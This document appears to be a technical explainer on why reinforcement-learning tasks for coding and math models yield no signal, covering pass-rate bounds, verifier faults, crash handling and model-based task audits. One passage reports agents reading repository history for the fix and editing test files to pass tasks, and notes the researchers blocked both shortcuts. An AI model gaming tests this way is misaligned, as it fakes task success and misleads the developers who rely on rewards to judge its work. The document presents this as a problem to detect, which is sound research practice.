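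ActFocus reduces noise on the assumption that the important decisions are in the actions, but it adds no information about which step caused the outcome. In the fifty-decision case, suppose two decisions are actions, 48 are reasoning, and α is 0.1. If an action settles the outcome, the number of attempts needed for the signal to equal the noise falls from 49 to about 1.5. If a reasoning decision settles it, the number rises to about 247. On WebShop, where the model has to compare products and rephrase its searches, removing all credit from the reasoning tokens eventually caused training to collapse.

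## How can one tell why a task gives no signal?

The fix for a task the model never passes depends on the cause. The model may lack a fact that a hint could supply, or the tests may reject correct solutions, in which case a hint won't help. The rewards are zero in both cases, so to find the cause, a developer has to look at the attempts or change something about the task and try again.

### What zero passes establish

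Setting (1 − p)^N, the chance that N attempts all fail at a pass rate of p, to 0.05 gives the highest pass rate that is compatible with N failures at 95% confidence:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

For large N this is close to 3/N.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest compatible pass rate | Mixed groups of eight at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 99% |
| 8 | 31% | 95% |
| 16 | 17% | 78% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 31% |
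| 256 | 1.2% | 9% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% | 2% |

After 64 failures, a task could therefore still give a learning signal in almost a third of its groups. This is the upper limit for a single task, and the average over many such tasks can be much lower. For the 147 problems that Zhu and Han's model had failed 64 times, the 2.2% success rate in eight new attempts corresponds to a pass rate of about 0.28% per attempt, assuming that all the problems had the same pass rate.

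Zhu and Han call a problem N-unsolvable if a given model finds no correct response in N attempts, so the label depends on the model and the number of attempts as well as the problem. A problem can also lose the label as the model trains. During ordinary GRPO training on their full set of 2,000 problems, the share of the 147 N-unsolvable problems that the model could solve in eight attempts rose to about 24% within 400 steps, then levelled off.

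The label also depends on the token limit, which can cut off correct responses. For coding agents, it depends on the agent program that the model runs in as well. Du and colleagues found that the same untrained model solved 64.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with OpenHands SDK and 57.2% with OpenCode.

### Failures the model did not cause

Some attempts score zero because something crashed. Du and colleagues exclude attempts that end in a timeout or a failed environment setup before computing advantages. This removed 2.4% of attempts with OpenHands SDK, 6.4% with OpenCode and 7.1% with Claude Code, although all three ran on the same infrastructure. Most exclusions with Claude Code were timeouts, while most with OpenCode were setup failures.

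If crashes were spread evenly across tasks, losing 7.1% of attempts would only lower a 50% pass rate to about 46%. But a task whose environment never starts has a pass rate of zero for every model. Counting crashes as failures can also create a false signal. If seven attempts pass and the eighth crashes, GRPO gives the crashed attempt an advantage of −2.65 and discourages whatever the model did before the crash. Without the crashed attempt, the rewards are all equal, so the advantages are zero.

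Attempts that reach the limit on turns or tokens keep their score in this system. Keeping the score is reasonable when the model has wasted its turns, but one cannot tell from the score whether a correct solution would have fitted within the limit. A generous limit can also become tight as responses grow during training. With OpenHands SDK, the average response grew from 43,500 to 90,900 tokens. A short time limit on grading for all tasks could also reject correct solutions, because the verification stage took 4.1 seconds at the median but 928.5 seconds at the 99th percentile.

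The logs of three troubled runs show why a fall in reward is not enough for a diagnosis:

- Average validation reward fell from 0.556 to 0.150. Only 60 of 172 attempts had reached the verifier, because task setup was failing.
- All 1,024 attempts ended after one turn. The software that reads the model's tool calls did not support the format the model used.
- Attempts shrank from about 19 turns to about one. Here the model had changed, and wrote its commands as ordinary text instead of issuing them as tool calls. Setup failures never exceeded 1.6% of attempts around the time of the collapse.

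Faulty software caused single-turn attempts in one run, and the model caused them in another. Du and colleagues caution that such evidence identifies plausible causes but does not prove them.

### Tests that separate the causes

After setting aside the crashed attempts, a developer can use the following tests to narrow down the cause:

| Test | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Run the reference solution through the verifier | A pass is possible | The environment, the verifier or the reference is faulty |
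| Run a different correct solution | The verifier accepts more than one design | The tests are too strict, or the description omits a requirement |
| State the missing requirement and resample | The omission caused failures, or the new text gave away part of the solution | Another obstacle remains |
| Supply the missing fact and resample | The model lacked the fact or failed to recall it | Another obstacle remains, or the model did not use the fact |
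| Start from part of a solution | The model can finish the task from there | The remaining steps are too hard, or the verifier is faulty |
| Allow more attempts, or longer ones | Successes are rare, or the limit was too tight | The pass rate is probably lower still, for an unknown reason |
| Try a stronger model | The task is possible, and the first model lacks something | The task is very hard or faulty |
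| Read the failed attempts | A shared error suggests what to test next | Varied errors make a single fault less likely, but do not rule it out |

A reference solution can pass even when the verifier rejects every correct answer. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models, describes this happening in an automated "task factory" that produced 9,220 tasks from Stack Exchange questions and arXiv papers. A coding agent wrote both the reference solution and the verifier. If it used the same wrong formula in both, the reference passed and correct answers failed. Such shared mistakes were the leading cause of tasks on which all four attempts falsely appeared to fail. The developers therefore don't let the reference and verifier share the code that derives the answer, and they separately check the expected answer by substituting it into the original problem.

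The reference can be right even when the failed attempts agree with each other. On one materials science task in the same collection, all four attempts converted GPa⁻¹ to TPa⁻¹ by dividing by 1,000 when they should have multiplied.

The reference can also be incomplete. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, discusses security tasks in which an agent must find an input that triggers a known bug. A common check accepts an input if it crashes the original program but not the patched one. If the official patch fixes only part of the bug, a correct input can crash both versions and fail the check. Xiaomi's developers instead compare the type and location of the crash with the original bug report, and base the task description on the same report.

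A single run of a solution can miss tests that give inconsistent results. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that removes working functionality from public code and has an agent rebuild it. Each reference solution is run in four fresh containers and the incomplete starting code in two, and every reference run must pass and every starting run must fail. *MiMo-V2.6* uses eight reruns. A test that randomly rejects a correct solution 10% of the time has a 66% chance of going unnoticed in four runs and a 43% chance in eight.

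### How many new passes count as evidence?

Suppose a model fails a task 64 times, then passes two of eight new attempts after the developer adds a requirement. If the change had no effect, the two passes were equally likely to fall anywhere among the 72 attempts, and the chance that both would fall among the last eight is 28/2,556, or about 1%. After only eight failures, the same result would have a 23% chance, and the model would need to pass four of the new attempts to bring the chance below 5%.

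These figures apply to one task chosen in advance. A developer who retests hundreds of tasks that had no passes will see some improve by luck, so they should also retry unaltered tasks, as in the SWE-Gym audit.

A new pass also needs checking, because an agent can pass a task that is not solvable from its description. Du and colleagues found agents reading the repository's history, which could contain the fix, at rates of 4.6% to 20.5%, and editing test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4%, before the researchers blocked both shortcuts. A stronger model's pass can be misleading in a similar way if the model remembers the original developers' solution.

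### When a result fits two causes

Adding a sentence to the prompt can supply either a missing requirement or a missing fact, and the pass rate may rise equally in both cases. The information is a missing requirement if the model could not have found it elsewhere. For example, a private function name that only the tests use has to go into the task description. The new name of a renamed library function is a missing fact, because it is in the library's documentation. Asking the model for the new name many times, outside the task, can show whether the model sometimes recalls it.

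A hint can supply both a fact and a first step. For example, "By Fermat's little theorem, 2^100 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101" names a theorem and applies it. A developer can test the two separately, using one prompt that states only the theorem and another that gives only the remainder. If the model sometimes passes when given only the theorem, it had probably failed to recall the theorem on its own. If only the remainder helps, the model probably had trouble applying the theorem.

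Showing the model the whole solution mainly tests the task and its verifier, because the model has little left to work out. For the problems that Zhu and Han's model still failed when given the full solution, it is therefore worth checking the reference answer, the answer format and the stronger model's solution.

A developer learns more by increasing the number of attempts and the length limit separately, because the two changes address different causes. If both increase at once and an attempt passes, the success could be a rare one or a solution that the old limit would have cut off.

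### Reading failed attempts

Du and colleagues used fixed rules to sort attempts at the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified by how far the agent got. The table compares the first and last validation rounds of the OpenHands SDK run:

| Outcome | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 63.8% | 68.6% |
| Edited the same file as the reference fix, but failed | 26.2% | 21.8% |
| Edited the wrong file | 6.4% | 3.0% |
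| Used up its budget while repeating itself | 1.6% | 5.4% |
| Made no edit | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Environment or verifier failed | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Training halved the share of attempts that edited the wrong file, but more attempts got stuck in repetition. The rules identify edits more reliably than repetition because edits are directly visible in the agent's actions.

The largest category of failures, in which the model edits the right file but fails the tests, is also the hardest to interpret. The edit may be wrong, or it may be a correct fix that an overly strict test rejects. To find out which, someone has to compare the edit and the test output with the task description.

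### Letting models audit the tasks

Reading attempts by hand is impractical for thousands of tasks, so some developers have models do it. *MiMo-V2.6* describes an audit in which a coding agent attempts each task four times. An auditing model then receives the task description, the tests, the reference fix and all four attempts with their logs. It first works out what a correct solution requires and whether the tests cover those requirements, then judges each attempt and compares its verdict with the reward. Tasks with a suspected false negative or false positive go on to further review.

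In *CodeMidas*, Ye and colleagues run a similar audit but reject tasks in which the reviewing model finds a verifier defect. Separately, they have a frontier model attempt each task several times, and they keep only tasks with both passes and failures. They acknowledge that when all attempts pass or all fail, the result alone doesn't show why, so this filter discards sound but hard tasks along with faulty ones.

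In *K2-Horizon*, some tasks require an agent to improve a numerical result, such as the error of a simulation method. For these tasks, the developers first confirm that the reference solution earns a high reward, then have a model make four attempts. They review the attempts to separate the model's own failures from ambiguous instructions, verifier defects and environment problems. For the task factory, a second model that has not seen how a task was built checks the task for ambiguity and verifier faults. When the verifier rejects a correct answer, the developers first fix the instructions, then the handling of answer formats, without lowering the standard for the subject matter.

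An audit based on four attempts can miss overly strict tests on hard tasks, because the auditor can see a test reject a correct solution only if at least one attempt is correct. The chance of getting at least one correct attempt is 94% if half of all attempts satisfy the task description, but only 34% if one in ten does. If the model cannot do the task at all, the auditor has to find the fault by reading the tests.

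Errors by the auditor also affect hard tasks heavily. If the auditor mistakes 5% of wrong solutions for correct ones, it has a 19% chance of reporting at least one nonexistent false negative on a sound task where all four attempts are wrong. A pipeline that rejects every flagged task would lose almost a fifth of such tasks.

There is little direct evidence about how often these auditors are right. Neither of the two Xiaomi papers measures its auditor's accuracy against human labels. The Qwen Team's judge scored about 81% on the alignment of descriptions with tests, which suggests that errors are common enough to matter.

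The indirect evidence is more encouraging. Ye and colleagues compared training on the 5,545 tasks they kept with training on about 8,000 that had not gone through cleaning, execution checks or filtering. The model trained on the filtered tasks scored 4.6 points higher on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, and 4.5 points higher on held-out tasks from *CodeMidas*. On SWE-bench Pro, the difference was only 0.6 points. Even a random 1,000 of the filtered tasks gave slightly better results than the unfiltered 8,000 on the first two tests. These results support the pipeline as a whole, but they do not show how much the reviewing model contributed, because the unfiltered tasks had gone through none of the checks.

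### One task, from the cheapest test to the most expensive

Suppose a task asks for a retry option in the download function of a Python library, and the base model fails all 64 attempts.

The developer starts with the existing logs, which take little effort to read. Six attempts crashed because a package server was down. Excluding them leaves 58 valid failures and raises the highest pass rate compatible with the results from 4.6% to 5.0%. Eight more attempts ran out of turns. Of the 50 that submitted a fix, 41 failed the same single test, which requires the wait to double after each failed download, although the task description mentions only "a wait between tries".

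Next, the developer runs some solutions through the verifier. At the median times Du and colleagues report, setting up the environment and running the tests takes about 12 seconds, while an agent works on a task for about 12 minutes. The reference solution passes all eight times. A different solution, which always waits one second, passes every test except the one for doubling. The task description allows this solution, so the doubling test enforces an unstated requirement.

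The developer adds the requirement to the description and makes eight new attempts. All eight fail, but for a new reason. The model now tries to double the wait with a networking library option that has been renamed in the installed version, so the program stops with an error. The developer adds a second sentence that tells the model to check the installed version's documentation, without giving the new name. Five of eight attempts pass. With the second sentence but not the first, none of eight passes. The task had two obstacles, and removing only one of them produced no passes.

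The doubling requirement has to stay in the description, because the model has no other way to learn of it. The advice about documentation may be unnecessary, since eight failures without it are compatible with a pass rate of up to 31%. The developer therefore runs 56 more attempts with only the requirement added, and three pass. The estimated pass rate is now 3 in 64, at which about a third of groups of eight would contain both passes and failures. The developer can therefore start training without adding the advice, writing a partial solution or paying for a stronger model.
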